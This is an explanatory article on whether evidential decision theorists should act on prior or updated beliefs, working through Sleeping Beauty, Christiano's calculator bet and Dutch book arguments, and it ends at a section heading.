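# Acting on a Prior or on Current Beliefs in Evidential Decision Theory

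## What is the difference between acting on a prior and acting on current beliefs?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one of its two main schools, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on choosing it, or more loosely, the act that would be the best news. The agent could calculate this expectation using its beliefs at the moment of choice or the beliefs it held before the evidence came in. Both methods recommend the same act in most decisions, but they can differ when the agent has copies or faces somebody who can predict its choice. Economists and philosophers met the problem in the 1990s and 2000s in puzzles about forgetful agents, and since 2009 writers on internet forums have argued over it as a problem for EDT itself.

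### Expected utility and updating

Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* has a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. She values passing at 1 if she has studied and at 5 if she has not, since she will also have had some fun. Failing is worth −8 after studying and −2 otherwise. She is 90% confident that she will pass if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. An EDT agent weights each outcome by its probability given the act:

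EU(a) = sum over outcomes of U(outcome) × P(outcome | a)

Studying has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. This result depends on passing being more probable conditional on studying than on not studying. If she gave passing the same probability on both acts, not studying would have the higher expected value, because it is better by 4 if she passes and by 6 if she fails.

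Suppose also that the examiners have picked either an easy paper or a hard one, and the student thinks the two equally likely. If she studies, she has a 90% chance of passing either paper. If she doesn't, she has a 40% chance of passing the easy paper and no chance of passing the hard one, so her overall chance is still 20%. Then a friend, who is right about such things four times in five, tells her that the paper is easy.

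Her prior probability of an easy paper, the one she assigns before taking the friend's report into account, is 0.5. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for learning, replaces it with her updated belief, the probability of an easy paper conditional on the report: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. Her chance of passing without study is now 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, which makes not studying worth 0.24. Studying is still worth 0.1, so she should not study.

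### Why an act can be evidence about copies

In causal decision theory (CDT), the rival school, an agent should weigh an act by what it causes. Studying helps the student pass, so the student would get the same advice from CDT. The two schools disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not cause.

Schwarz's example is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners each decide whether to confess. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. Whatever her partner does, a prisoner serves less time by confessing, so a causal decision theorist would confess. But suppose the partner is so much like her that she is 80% confident they will choose alike. Then confessing has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4, and silence has 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−8) = −2.4, so an EDT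 agent stays silent. Defenders of CDT object that her silence is only evidence that her partner will stay silent and does nothing to cause it. The debate over priors is mostly among people who accept the EDT answer here, or at least take it seriously.

If the 80% becomes 100%, the partner is an exact copy, and the only possible outcomes for the prisoners are five years each and one year each. More broadly, copies are agents whose choices are the same as the agent's own or strongly correlated with it. Lukas Finnveden, on the forum LessWrong, describes an EDT agent with many copies as imagining that it controls all their decisions at once. "Control" here means that when the agent learns what it is going to do, it also learns what the copies are going to do, not that it influences them.

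A copy can also be the same person on another day, provided that she reasons from the same information and doesn't remember her earlier choice. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) mentions a reading, going back to John Isbell in 1957, in which the decision maker is an organisation. Its members have the same interests, act at different moments, and must follow the same simple instructions because they cannot tell each other what has happened.

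Some correlations disappear once the agent takes into account what it already knows. Schwarz discusses a smoker who believes that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. In a toy model with a strong correlation, EDT assigns −7 to smoking and −2 to abstaining, which looks absurd if abstaining protects nobody. Defenders of EDT reply that a smoker who has noticed her desire already has evidence that she has the gene, and that smoking adds no more. This reply is harder to apply to copies, because an agent can know its desires and still be undecided, and its decision is then new evidence about everyone going through the same reasoning.

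### The two rules

Let O be what the agent has observed, a an act open to it, and U its utility. An updating EDT agent (forum writers call it "updateful") picks the act that maximises

E[U | I do a, I saw O]

A prior-based EDT agent ("updateless") picks the act that maximises

E[U | agents like me who saw O do a]

where the expectation uses the prior. The conditions look alike, but only the updating agent's condition includes O itself. Conditioning on "I saw O" removes every world in which the agent did not see O. The prior-based agent conditions on a fact about how agents of its kind respond to O, and that can be a fact even in worlds where nobody sees O. So no world drops out merely because of what the agent has seen. In Finnveden's illustration, an agent that sees a blue sky keeps the worlds without blue skies in its prior. It then looks for the best action to put into "an agent like me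 who has seen a blue sky would take action A".

A prior-based agent's actions may well depend on the evidence it sees. For example, the student could decide before meeting her friend that she will study if the report is "hard" and not if it is "easy". She would then be using the report without revising the prior she used to evaluate the plan.

DiGiovanni (*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, 2024) describes a prior-based agent as doing what is best ex ante, as judged before the evidence came in, and an updating agent as doing what is best given what it knows when it acts. DiGiovanni also separates the question of how an agent should form beliefs from the question of which expectation it should maximise. A prior-based agent may hold updated beliefs, but it doesn't use them to score its acts, so the updating rule it favours makes no difference to its choices.

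The prior-based rule comes from updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009. The forum's wiki entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, distinguishes two versions. In UDT 1.0, the agent uses the prior to score one act at a time. Dai then noticed that such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose somebody tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have answered differently on seeing the other side. An agent that scores only its present answer must guess what it would have said in the other case. If it expects that it would have said "$10", then "$10" is its best answer now too. In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a whole policy, which specifies an act for every observation, and the best policy is to answer "$20" either way. When only one observation calls for a decision, the two versions are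 equivalent.

### Why they usually agree

For a lone agent in ordinary circumstances, both rules rank acts in the same order. The proof assumes that the agent has no copies and that its act affects utility only in worlds where it sees O. It also assumes that the agent's tendency to do a on seeing O is no evidence about whether O will occur or what the worlds without O are like.

Write d(a) for "agents like me who saw O do a". The prior-based score is a sum over possible worlds w:

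Score(a) = sum over w of P(w | d(a)) × U(w, a)

Split the sum into worlds with O and worlds without it. In the worlds without O the agent never gets to do a, so their part of the sum is the same for every act. Call it K. In the worlds with O, d(a) amounts to "I do a", and the definition of conditional probability gives

P(w | d(a)) = P(O) × P(w | I do a, I saw O)

The factor P(O) is the same for every world and every act, so it comes out of the sum:

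Score(a) = P(O) × E[U | I do a, I saw O] + K

Multiplying the value of every act by the same positive number and adding the same constant cannot change which act has the highest value. In the exam case, the friend reports "easy" with probability 0.5. If the report is "hard", the student does best to study, which is worth 0.1, so the constant K is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Under the prior, not studying after hearing "easy" scores 0.5 × 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.17, and studying scores 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.10. The gap between the scores is smaller than under current beliefs, but not studying still scores higher.

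Bayesians use nearly the same algebra to defend updating. Following a 1976 paper by Peter M. Brown, Pettigrew (2012) proves in *Bayesian epistemology III* that an agent who will have to act on what it learns should expect to do at least as well by conditioning on the evidence as by changing its beliefs in any other way. The proof cancels the prior probability of each piece of evidence, as above, and sums the results. But Pettigrew assigns a utility to an act only at worlds where the agent has the evidence on which it acts. The argument therefore covers exactly the situations in which an EDT agent could equally well have acted on its prior, and gives no reason to act on updated beliefs in other situations.

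Game theorists have a parallel result about plans. Piccione and Rubinstein call a plan time consistent if the agent, at each decision point it reaches, sees no better plan for the remaining decisions. If the agent has perfect recall (it remembers everything it has seen and done), a plan is optimal if and only if it is time consistent. With imperfect recall, neither property guarantees the other. Their example is an absentminded driver on a motorway with two exits. The first exit is worth 0 to him, the second is worth 4, and missing both takes him to a motel worth 1. When he reaches a junction, he cannot tell which one it is. Before he sets off, his best plan is to leave at each junction with probability 1/3, which is worth about 1.33. On the road, if he gives each junction a probability in proportion to how often he would find himself there, he will want to revise that plan, even though his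 preferences have not changed and he always knew he would reach a junction. If he assigns probabilities this way, the only plan he would not want to revise is to leave at each junction with probability 5/9, which is worth about 1.19.

### Where they part

The proof can fail in two ways. The first is that the number of copies who see O may differ from world to world. "I saw O" is then evidence about which of the world's inhabitants the agent might be, as well as about the world itself. Philosophers disagree about how to form such self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who, where or when one is within a world. The agent's act also counts several times in a world with many copies. As a result, P(O) may no longer factor out of the sum. This problem arises even when an agent simply bets on the answer of a slightly unreliable calculator while its copies all consult calculators of their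 own.

The other way is that the act, or the agent's readiness to perform it, matters in worlds that the evidence has excluded. In an example from the LessWrong wiki, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, and Bob can tell whether she means it. Suppose a theft lowers Alice's utility by 10, revenge lowers it by another 5, and Bob steals with probability 0.9 if she would let it go but only 0.1 if she would take revenge. Once he has stolen, revenge leaves her at −15 and letting it go at −10, so an updating Alice lets it go. By her prior, being someone who lets it go has an expected utility of 0.9 × (−10) = −9, and being someone who takes revenge has 0.1 × (−15) = −1.5. Most of the benefit of revenge lies in worlds with no theft, which an updating Alice has ruled out by the time she decides. In terms of the proof, P(O) and K now both depend on a. Counterfactual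 mugging, in which a predictor asks for money after a coin toss and would have paid out on the other result only to people who hand it over, has the same structure.

### Sleeping Beauty and Dutch books

The standard example of a varying number of copies is the Sleeping Beauty problem. *Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025) quotes the version that the philosopher Adam Elga published in 2000. In the usual telling, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she does not remember the earlier waking. She cannot tell what day it is when she wakes, and she knows all of this in advance. The problem is how confident she should be, on waking, that the coin landed heads.

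Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, sets out the two main answers. Halfers say the probability of heads is 1/2, because Beauty was going to wake at least once however the coin fell, so waking gives her no evidence about the coin. Thirders say it is 1/3, because only one of the three possible wakings happens after heads, and if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of all her wakings would be heads wakings. Three years before Elga, Piccione and Rubinstein described a problem with this structure and found both sets of beliefs reasonable, one giving each of the three wakings probability 1/3 and the other giving 1/2 to the heads waking and 1/4 to each of the two tails wakings.

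One way to choose between the answers is to see how Beauty would bet. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together lose money whatever happens. It is diachronic if the bets come at different times. The bookmaker must not use information that the agent lacks, since anyone who knows the result can beat a bettor. Piccione and Rubinstein note that an agent with the halfer's beliefs would accept, at every waking, a deal that pays $1.10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Over the whole experiment, this gives her an even chance of winning $1.10 or losing $2. The deal is bad, but it is not a Dutch book because she might win, so it is a weaker objection to her beliefs than a certain loss would be.

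Christopher Hitchcock constructed a genuine Dutch book against halfers in 2004, and Conitzer retells it. On Sunday, Beauty is offered a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. At each waking, she is offered another that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A halfer considers each bet fair and would want to take it if a small sweetener were added. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 and wins 10. If it lands tails, she wins 15 but loses 10 twice because she wakes twice. Either way, she loses 5 overall.

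But this assumes that she weighs only her current waking. Kai Draper and Joel Pust replied that a halfer who follows EDT would turn the second bet down. Her Monday and Tuesday selves are copies, so if she accepts the bet now, she can infer that she also accepts it on the other day if the coin landed tails. She therefore weighs a gain of 10 on heads against a loss of 20 on tails, which at even odds has an expected value of −5. Conitzer later wrote in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) that Dutch book arguments generally favour thirders, although some philosophers think a halfer can resist them by adopting EDT. Abramowitz disputes a premise that many of these arguments share, that Beauty should maximise the expected value of her bets. Abramowitz finds that if Beauty instead follows a strategy for long-run growth, she is safe from diachronic Dutch books as a thirder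 but not as a halfer.

A prior-based Beauty does not need an opinion about what day it is. She evaluates the plan "accept whenever I wake" from Sunday's standpoint, at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5, and declines. A thirder who updates and follows EDT also declines, but she calculates (1/3) × 10 + (2/3) × (−20) = −10. If the prize on heads rises from 10 to 30, the plan is worth +5 by the prior, so the prior-based Beauty accepts. The updating thirder values it at about −3.3 and declines a bet that on Sunday she would have wanted to accept.

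Updating thus seems to lead EDT agents into bad choices, and acting on the prior seems to avoid them. But Finnveden points out that nobody has a finished prior to act on, because people work out most of their beliefs only when a question comes up.

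## Why does an updating agent count its evidence twice?

An updating EDT agent can bet as if it had seen its evidence twice even without the unusual features of Sleeping Beauty, who loses her memory and wakes a number of times that depends on a coin flip. The computer scientist Paul Christiano describes such a bet in *EDT with updating double counts*. In his example, nobody forgets anything, and the same number of people exist whatever the truth turns out to be.

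### The calculator bet

Let X be a mathematical statement that the agent cannot settle in its head. Christiano's example is that 139926 is a quadratic residue modulo 314159, meaning that some square number leaves a remainder of 139926 when divided by 314159. The agent gives X a prior probability of 1/2. It then consults a calculator that is right 99% of the time, and the calculator displays "true". Somebody offers the agent a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if X is false.

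If the agent is alone, it should refuse the bet. Its updated probability for X is 0.99, so the bet's expected value is 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01. It should risk at most $99 to win $1.

Now suppose the universe contains a very large number N of copies of the agent, each with its own calculator and the same question about X. The copies who see "true" all receive the same offer, and they all make the same decision. The agent cares about the copies' total winnings. The number of copies who see "true" is 0.99N if X is true, but only 0.01N if X is false, because then only the copies whose calculators made a mistake see it.

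The updating agent first raises its probability for X to 0.99 and then works out what the copies would win or lose in each case:

EU(accept) = 0.99 × 0.99N × 1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × 1,000 = 0.9801N − 0.1N ≈ +0.88N

Refusing is worth nothing, so it accepts. The prior-based agent uses the same numbers of copies but leaves the probability of X at 1/2:

Score(accept) = 0.5 × 0.99N × 1 − 0.5 × 0.01N × 1,000 = 0.495N − 5N ≈ −4.5N

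It refuses.

To see which figure matches the actual winnings and losses, suppose there are 100 copies and exactly one of their calculators is wrong about each statement. The copies face 200 statements, half of them true, and accept the bet whenever they see "true". When a statement is true, 99 copies win $1 each, and when it is false, one copy loses $1,000. Over all 200 statements, they win $9,900 and lose $100,000.

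The updated probability was accurate, since the copies won 9,900 of the 10,000 bets they accepted. The updating agent's forecast of +0.88N, or $88 for 100 copies, is also correct as an average over bettors. If each of the 10,000 bettors reported how much all the copies together made on the statement they bet on, the 9,900 who bet on true statements would report a gain of $99, and the 100 who bet on false ones would report a loss of $1,000, for an average of $88.01. But this average gives the good results too much weight, because 99 bettors report each gain and only one reports each loss.

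### How the odds get squared

The same calculation works for any evidence. Let p be the probability that a copy sees "true" if X is true, and q the probability that it sees "true" if X is false. The likelihood ratio L = p/q measures how strongly a reading of "true" favours X. Suppose the bet wins w if X is true and loses l if it is false.

By Bayes' theorem, updating multiplies the odds on X by L:

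P(X | "true") / P(not X | "true") = prior odds × L

There are pN bettors if X is true and qN if it is false. The updating agent therefore accepts when

P(X | "true") × pN × w > P(not X | "true") × qN × l

Rearranging gives the largest loss it will risk per dollar of winnings:

l / w < prior odds × L × (p / q) = prior odds × L²

The prior-based agent has P(X) and P(not X) in place of the updated probabilities, so it accepts when

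l / w < prior odds × L

With even prior odds and a 99% reliable calculator, the limits are 99² = 9,801 to 1 and 99 to 1. A loss of $1,000 lies between them, which is why the two agents disagree about Christiano's bet. Weaker evidence produces a smaller gap:

| Calculator's reliability | Prior-based agent's limit | Updating agent's limit | Probability of X that would justify the updating agent's limit for a lone bettor |
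|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 9,801 to 1 | 99.99% |

A lone agent would reach the squared ratio after two independent calculators had both shown "true", but the updating agent has seen only one. It still counts its prior only once, so if X starts with a probability of 1/10, the limits fall to a ninth of what they were, 1,089 to 1 and 11 to 1.

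Conitzer finds the same fault in a version of Sleeping Beauty in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* At each waking, Beauty chooses Left, which pays 5 if the coin landed heads, or Right, which pays 2 if it landed tails. On Sunday, always choosing Left is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and always choosing Right is worth 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 2, because she collects twice after tails. But a thirder who follows EDT values Left at (1/3) × 5 = 5/3 and Right at (2/3) × 2 × 2 = 8/3, so she chooses Right. She counts the two tails wakings twice, once in the probability of 2/3 and again when she doubles the payoff. She would prefer Left only if the heads prize were above 8, whereas under the prior Left is better whenever the prize is above 4.

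### What the result depends on

Christiano assumes that the agent has impartial values, has many copies facing the same decision, treats uncertainty about mathematics like any other uncertainty, and updates before it chooses. If any of these assumptions fails, the squared odds can disappear.

An agent with impartial values cares about the copies' total winnings, whoever receives them. One commenter objected that such an agent has no proper utility function, because the value of its winnings seems to depend on how likely it was to win. Another replied that all the copies live in one big universe, so their total winnings are an ordinary fact about that universe.

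A selfish agent cares only about its own $1 or $1,000 and values the bet at −$9.01, like the lone agent. For this agent, the proof that the two rules agree still works. By the prior, it has a 99% chance of facing the bet if X is true and a 1% chance if X is false. Once it has seen "true", it faces the bet for certain either way, and the updated probability of X accounts for those chances instead. For the impartial agent, updating doesn't replace any such chances, because the copies' total is the same whichever copy it is. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, DiGiovanni's reply to these arguments, stresses that Christiano gives no reason for agents who are not impartial to avoid updating.

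Christiano thinks a universe with many copies is plausible, most of all because of interpretations of quantum mechanics in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs. But the effect does not need a vast universe. Suppose that there are N copies in all and that their calculators err independently. The agent knows that it has itself seen "true", and it expects a share of the others to have seen the same, so its limit is

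99 × (1 + 0.99 × (N − 1)) / (1 + 0.01 × (N − 1))

This gives 99 to 1 for a lone agent, about 195 to 1 for two copies and about 4,900 to 1 for a hundred. Twelve copies are enough for the agent to accept Christiano's bet.

Double counting also requires the copies' decisions to be correlated. If the agent's choice is no evidence about what the others will do, the agent has only its own bet to consider, and updating gives the ordinary odds of 99 to 1. DiGiovanni warns that an agent that gives up updating to avoid counting its evidence twice may count it less than once if its copies' choices are only weakly correlated with its own. In the calculator bet, an agent that kept its probability at 1/2 and considered only its own $1 or $1,000 would ignore the calculator altogether.

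The third assumption lets the agent assign probability 1/2 to a statement that enough calculation would settle. Christiano says that a similar case would work without mathematics, but mathematics makes the correlation clearest, because X is true for every copy or for none. Suppose instead that each copy bets on a coin tossed in its own room. About half the coins land heads. If the copies who see "heads" on a 99% reliable detector all accept the bet, about 0.495N win and 0.005N lose, for a total of about −4.5N whichever way the agent's own coin fell. Updating does no harm here, because the agent's own coin doesn't indicate how many copies share its evidence.

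But the calculators' mistakes must differ from copy to copy. If a single fault made every calculator wrong, either all N copies would see "true" or none would. An agent that saw "true" would then count N bettors whether X was true or false, and its limit would be 99 to 1.

The remaining assumption is that the agent updates before it chooses, and Christiano rejects it. Some readers of the post looked for the mistake elsewhere.

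### Counting the copies who saw "false"

One suggestion is that the agent goes wrong by ignoring the copies whose calculators displayed "false". With a prior of 1/2, those copies' position mirrors the agent's own, so if the agent cares about all the copies and can predict what they will do, it should take them into account too.

Suppose, then, that every copy bets on whatever its own calculator shows, again risking $1,000 to win $1. If X is true, the copies who saw "true" win and those who saw "false" lose:

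0.99N × 1 − 0.01N × 1,000 = −9.01N

If X is false, the copies who saw "false" win and those who saw "true" lose, and the total is again −9.01N. The agent's confidence in X no longer matters because the total is the same either way, so even an updating agent refuses. For other stakes, it accepts when 0.99w exceeds 0.01l, so its limit returns to 99 to 1.

The calculation is correct for a different bet. In the original, the copies who see "false" need not receive an offer. If they don't, they have no winnings or losses to include, so the agent arrives at 9,801 to 1 however much it cares about them. Another commenter made the same comparison to defend those odds, arguing that the original bet spares the copies some losses.

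Even if everyone is offered a bet, the updating agent must treat its own decision to bet on X as evidence that copies who saw "false" will bet against X. This is reasonable when the prior is 1/2 and the two groups are mirror images. With a prior of 0.9, the calculator's reading would justify odds of 891 to 1 on X for a lone agent who saw "true", but only 11 to 1 against X for one who saw "false". The first should accept a chance to risk $100 to win $1 and the second should refuse, so neither can assume that the other is doing the same thing.

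In the discussion under Christiano's post, Finnveden argues, without reporting an experiment, that reinforcement learning could produce the same double counting without any explicit updating. Reinforcement learning makes a program more likely to repeat actions that have brought it high rewards. Suppose 100 identical programs are each rewarded according to the total that all of them win, and share a random seed so that they try the same actions at the same time. Each round, the bet is offered at random either only to the programs that saw "true" or only to those that saw "false". If the group with the right answer bets, 99 programs each receive a reward of 99. If the group with the wrong answer bets, a single program receives −1,000. The 99 positive rewards add up to 9,801, which outweighs the single −1,000, so the programs learn to accept, even though together they win $99 in one kind of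 round and lose $1,000 in the other. If both groups bet in every round, each program would receive 99 − 1,000 = −901 and would learn to refuse.

### Updating as a description of the calculation

According to Christiano, the agent uses the calculator's reading twice, first when it forms its belief about X and again when it considers how many copies would have seen the same reading if X were true. An EDT agent cannot easily give up the second step. If it cares about everyone like it, and their decisions all correlate with its own, then a world with twice as many of them matters twice as much. Christiano says that rejecting this basically means rejecting EDT.

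So the agent has to drop the first step, updating, although it looks like the safer of the two. Christiano argues that the usual justifications for Bayesian updating are themselves about decisions. Some rest on counting the observers in different possible worlds who would have the agent's evidence, which the EDT calculation already does. Others are Dutch book arguments, which restrict the odds at which an agent should bet. Neither kind shows what probabilities an impartial agent should use in its expected utility calculation before it has worked out how to bet. Pettigrew's proof does not show this either, because it does not cover cases where the two rules disagree.

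On this view, updating describes what happens inside the calculation. The prior-based agent multiplies the prior probability of X by the share of copies who see "true" if X is true, which gives 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. If X is false, the same calculation gives 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. These are the two quantities that Bayes' theorem compares, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.99 and 0.01. Somebody who watched the agent bet would conclude that it was 99% confident in X, although it never replaced its prior of 1/2. If "belief" means the odds at which an agent will bet, as it often does, then beliefs are an output of EDT rather than an input. Christiano treats causality similarly, as a useful description of good decision-making that EDT does not need as an input. The prior still needs support from other principles, such as a preference for simple hypotheses.

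However, betting odds are an awkward substitute for beliefs because they also depend on how the bet works. Suppose the copies who see "true" decide together on a single bet, which wins $1 or loses $1,000 for the whole group. With so many calculators, some copies will see "true" whether or not X is true, so by the prior the group should accept at most even odds. An updating agent would accept up to 99 to 1. Its limit is again 99 times the prior-based agent's, but this time 99 to 1 looks too high from the ex ante standpoint. The calculator's reliability therefore does not always determine the right odds for an impartial agent, even if 99 to 1 is the obvious answer in Christiano's original case.

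Unlike EDT, causal decision theory (CDT) needs the update, because a CDT agent considers only the bet it can affect. If it left the probability of X at 1/2, it would value the bet at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1,000 and would never accept worse than even odds, whatever the calculator showed. With updating, it would accept odds of up to 99 to 1. A comment under *EDT with updating double counts* accordingly describes the argument as one against updating in all non-causal decision theories. It would apply, for example, to an agent that counts its logical influence over its copies but does not follow EDT.

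Evidence can also change whom an agent cares about, which Christiano treats as a matter of values. Suppose a person is split into copies A and B, each with a button. If A presses, A loses $1 and B gains $2, while B's button does nothing. Before they know which copy they are, both have reason to press. If A then sees the letter "A" and learns which copy it is, it no longer has reason to press if it is selfish, but it does if it still cares about B. Christiano points out that two agents could benefit from agreeing to value each other's welfare, and that copies are in a good position to agree because they start out the same.

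DiGiovanni disputes the claim that updating lacks a justification of its own. If simplicity and similar virtues can help to choose a prior, DiGiovanni sees no principled reason why they should not also help to choose an updating rule. Having beliefs may be a basic part of being an agent, and the agent checks those beliefs against principles of good reasoning and then uses them to act. DiGiovanni also finds it ad hoc to give up updating because of the calculator bet. The double counting depends on EDT and on impartial values, so an agent that gave up updating for this reason would have to let its picture of the world depend on its ethics and on its confidence in a decision theory.

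These are good reasons for an agent to hold updated beliefs, but weaker reasons to use those beliefs in the EDT formula. So far, though, the case against using them there rests on a judgement about which odds are reasonable, which is easier to dismiss than a Dutch book would be.

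## Can an updating agent be led into a certain loss?

The calculator bet loses money only on average, and people who disagree about decision theory also disagree about how to calculate the average. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, suggest that this makes Dutch books more convincing than expected losses. There are at least two Dutch books against updating EDT agents. One works against thirders in the ordinary Sleeping Beauty problem, and the other adds coloured rooms and works against halfers as well as thirders.

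### Briggs's bets against thirders

Hitchcock's bets trap halfers who follow CDT, but a halfer who follows EDT turns the waking bet down. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, gives a pair of bets that traps thirders who follow EDT. (The chapter on Sleeping Beauty came out separately in 2010.) A bookmaker offers Beauty one bet on Sunday and another every time she wakes:

| | Heads | Tails |
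|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | 15 + 2ε | −15 + ε |
| Waking bet, Monday | −20 + ε | 5 + ε |
| Waking bet, Tuesday | (asleep) | 5 + ε |
| Total | −5 + 3ε | −5 + 3ε |

Here ε is a tiny sweetener. On Sunday she thinks heads and tails equally likely, so the Sunday bet is worth 0.5 × (15 + 2ε) + 0.5 × (−15 + ε) = 1.5ε, and she accepts. On waking, she gives heads a probability of 1/3 and expects to win 5 + ε twice if the coin landed tails. The waking bet is therefore worth

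(1/3) × (−20 + ε) + (2/3) × 2 × (5 + ε) = 5ε/3

This is slightly more than nothing, so she accepts again, and loses 5 − 3ε however the coin fell.

From the ex ante standpoint, Beauty's mistake is accepting the waking bet. On Sunday, the expected value of accepting it at every waking is 0.5 × (−20 + ε) + 0.5 × 2 × (5 + ε) = −5 + 1.5ε, so a Beauty who acts on her prior refuses it. Without the Sunday bet, accepting the waking bets would lose her about 20 on heads and win her about 10 on tails. The Sunday bet only moves about 15 from tails to heads, so that she loses about 5 either way.

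A bookmaker can do the same to Christiano's copies. Before consulting its calculator, each copy accepts an even bet that loses $5.495 if X is true and wins $5.495 if it is false. The copies who then see "true" take Christiano's bet as well. With very many copies, the average loss is about $4.50 per copy whether X is true or false. Betting at the squared odds therefore leads to a near-certain loss for the group. Finnveden has built a Dutch book of this kind around mathematical proofs.

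Briggs requires that a Dutch book work even on an agent who knows the whole betting arrangement. Joseph Halpern had earlier proposed a Dutch book against thirders in which the waking bet loses 20 on heads and wins 10 on tails. This works only if the bookmaker offers the waking bet once, on Monday. Beauty can then infer from the offer that it is Monday, so her probability of heads returns to 1/2 and she refuses. If the bookmaker instead offers the bet at both wakings and the coin lands tails, she wins 20 in total, loses 15 on the Sunday bet and gains 5 overall. Briggs's waking bet pays half as much on tails, so the bookmaker can offer it at every waking and Beauty learns nothing from the offer.

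### Which combinations are safe

Suppose that Beauty wakes N(w) times in world w, and that a bet pays X(w) each time she accepts it there. By the prior, always accepting is worthwhile if

sum over w of P(w) × N(w) × X(w) > 0

A halfer who follows EDT uses this test. She leaves the probabilities alone and multiplies each payoff by N(w), because she expects to make the same choice at every waking. A thirder who follows CDT uses the same test. She considers only the present bet, but her probability for each world is already proportional to P(w) × N(w). A thirder who follows EDT multiplies both the probability and the payoff by N(w), so she squares it, much as the updating agent squares the calculator's likelihood ratio. A halfer who follows CDT does not multiply by N(w) at all.

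| Beauty's position | Most she will risk on heads to win 1 on tails at each waking | Dutch book in the ordinary problem |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer, CDT | 1 | Hitchcock's |
| Thirder, CDT | 2 | None |
| Halfer, EDT | 2 | None |
| Thirder, EDT | 4 | Briggs's |

A prior-based Beauty also risks at most 2. An agent with this limit accepts only bets that have a positive expected value as judged on Sunday. Any collection of such bets also has a positive expected value, so it cannot lose money in every world. Briggs gives a longer proof, which compares Beauty with an imaginary agent who bets once per world at stakes multiplied by the number of wakings.

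The result covers only halfers who stay at 1/2 when they learn that it is Monday. The philosopher David Lewis, a halfer, thought Beauty should then raise her probability of heads to 2/3. Suppose such a halfer accepts an even bet of 15 on tails on Sunday. When she learns that it is Monday, she also accepts a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 20 on tails. She loses 5 either way. Following EDT does not prevent this loss, because she makes each bet only once. Draper and Pust constructed a Dutch book against this kind of halfer.

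Briggs concludes that evidential decision theorists should be halfers and causal decision theorists should be thirders. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study a solution concept that likewise pairs EDT with a generalised form of halfing. In *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, Zhang (2026) uses Briggs's pairing to argue for halfing, claiming that CDT is the wrong theory for Sleeping Beauty and that thirders are therefore open to a Dutch book.

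### Conitzer's coloured rooms

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer drops this assumption. In Conitzer's variant, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and can observe only the colour of her room. As before, she doesn't remember Monday when she wakes on Tuesday. Two fair coins determine the colours. The first has a white side and a black side and sets Monday's colour. The second has a grey side and a side marked "opposite". If it lands grey, Tuesday's room is grey. If it lands opposite, Tuesday's room is black after a white Monday and white after a black one.

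Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers Beauty a "grey bet", which costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, the bookmaker offers her an "opposite bet", which costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin landed opposite. There is no offer in a grey room. The four possible worlds each have a probability of 1/4:

| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
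|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey bet | 22 | −20 | −20 | 22 |
| Opposite bet, Monday | −24 | 9 | 9 | −24 |
| Opposite bet, Tuesday | no offer | 9 | 9 | no offer |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The grey bet is worth 0.5 × 22 − 0.5 × 20 = 1, so Beauty accepts it. If she then wakes in a white room, she can rule out the world in which Monday is black and Tuesday grey. Each of the three remaining worlds has two wakings, exactly one of them in a white room, so halfers and thirders agree that each world has a probability of 1/3. Only a more unusual rule would give another answer, such as one that doesn't count grey-room wakings, and Conitzer thinks such a rule would be hard to justify without considering which bets are on offer.

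The probability that the second coin landed opposite is therefore 2/3. In that case, Beauty also faces the bet in a black room on the other day. If she treats her choice now as evidence that she makes the same choice there, accepting wins 9 on each day. The bet is then worth (2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = 4, so she accepts. The same reasoning leads her to accept in a black room, so she loses 2 in every world.

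Accepting the opposite bet whenever it is offered has an expected value of 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 24 = −3 under the prior. A prior-based EDT agent therefore refuses it, keeps the grey bet and expects to gain 1. Conitzer presents the result as a serious problem for EDT, but the Dutch book works only if the EDT agent also updates.

### Why white is evidence about black

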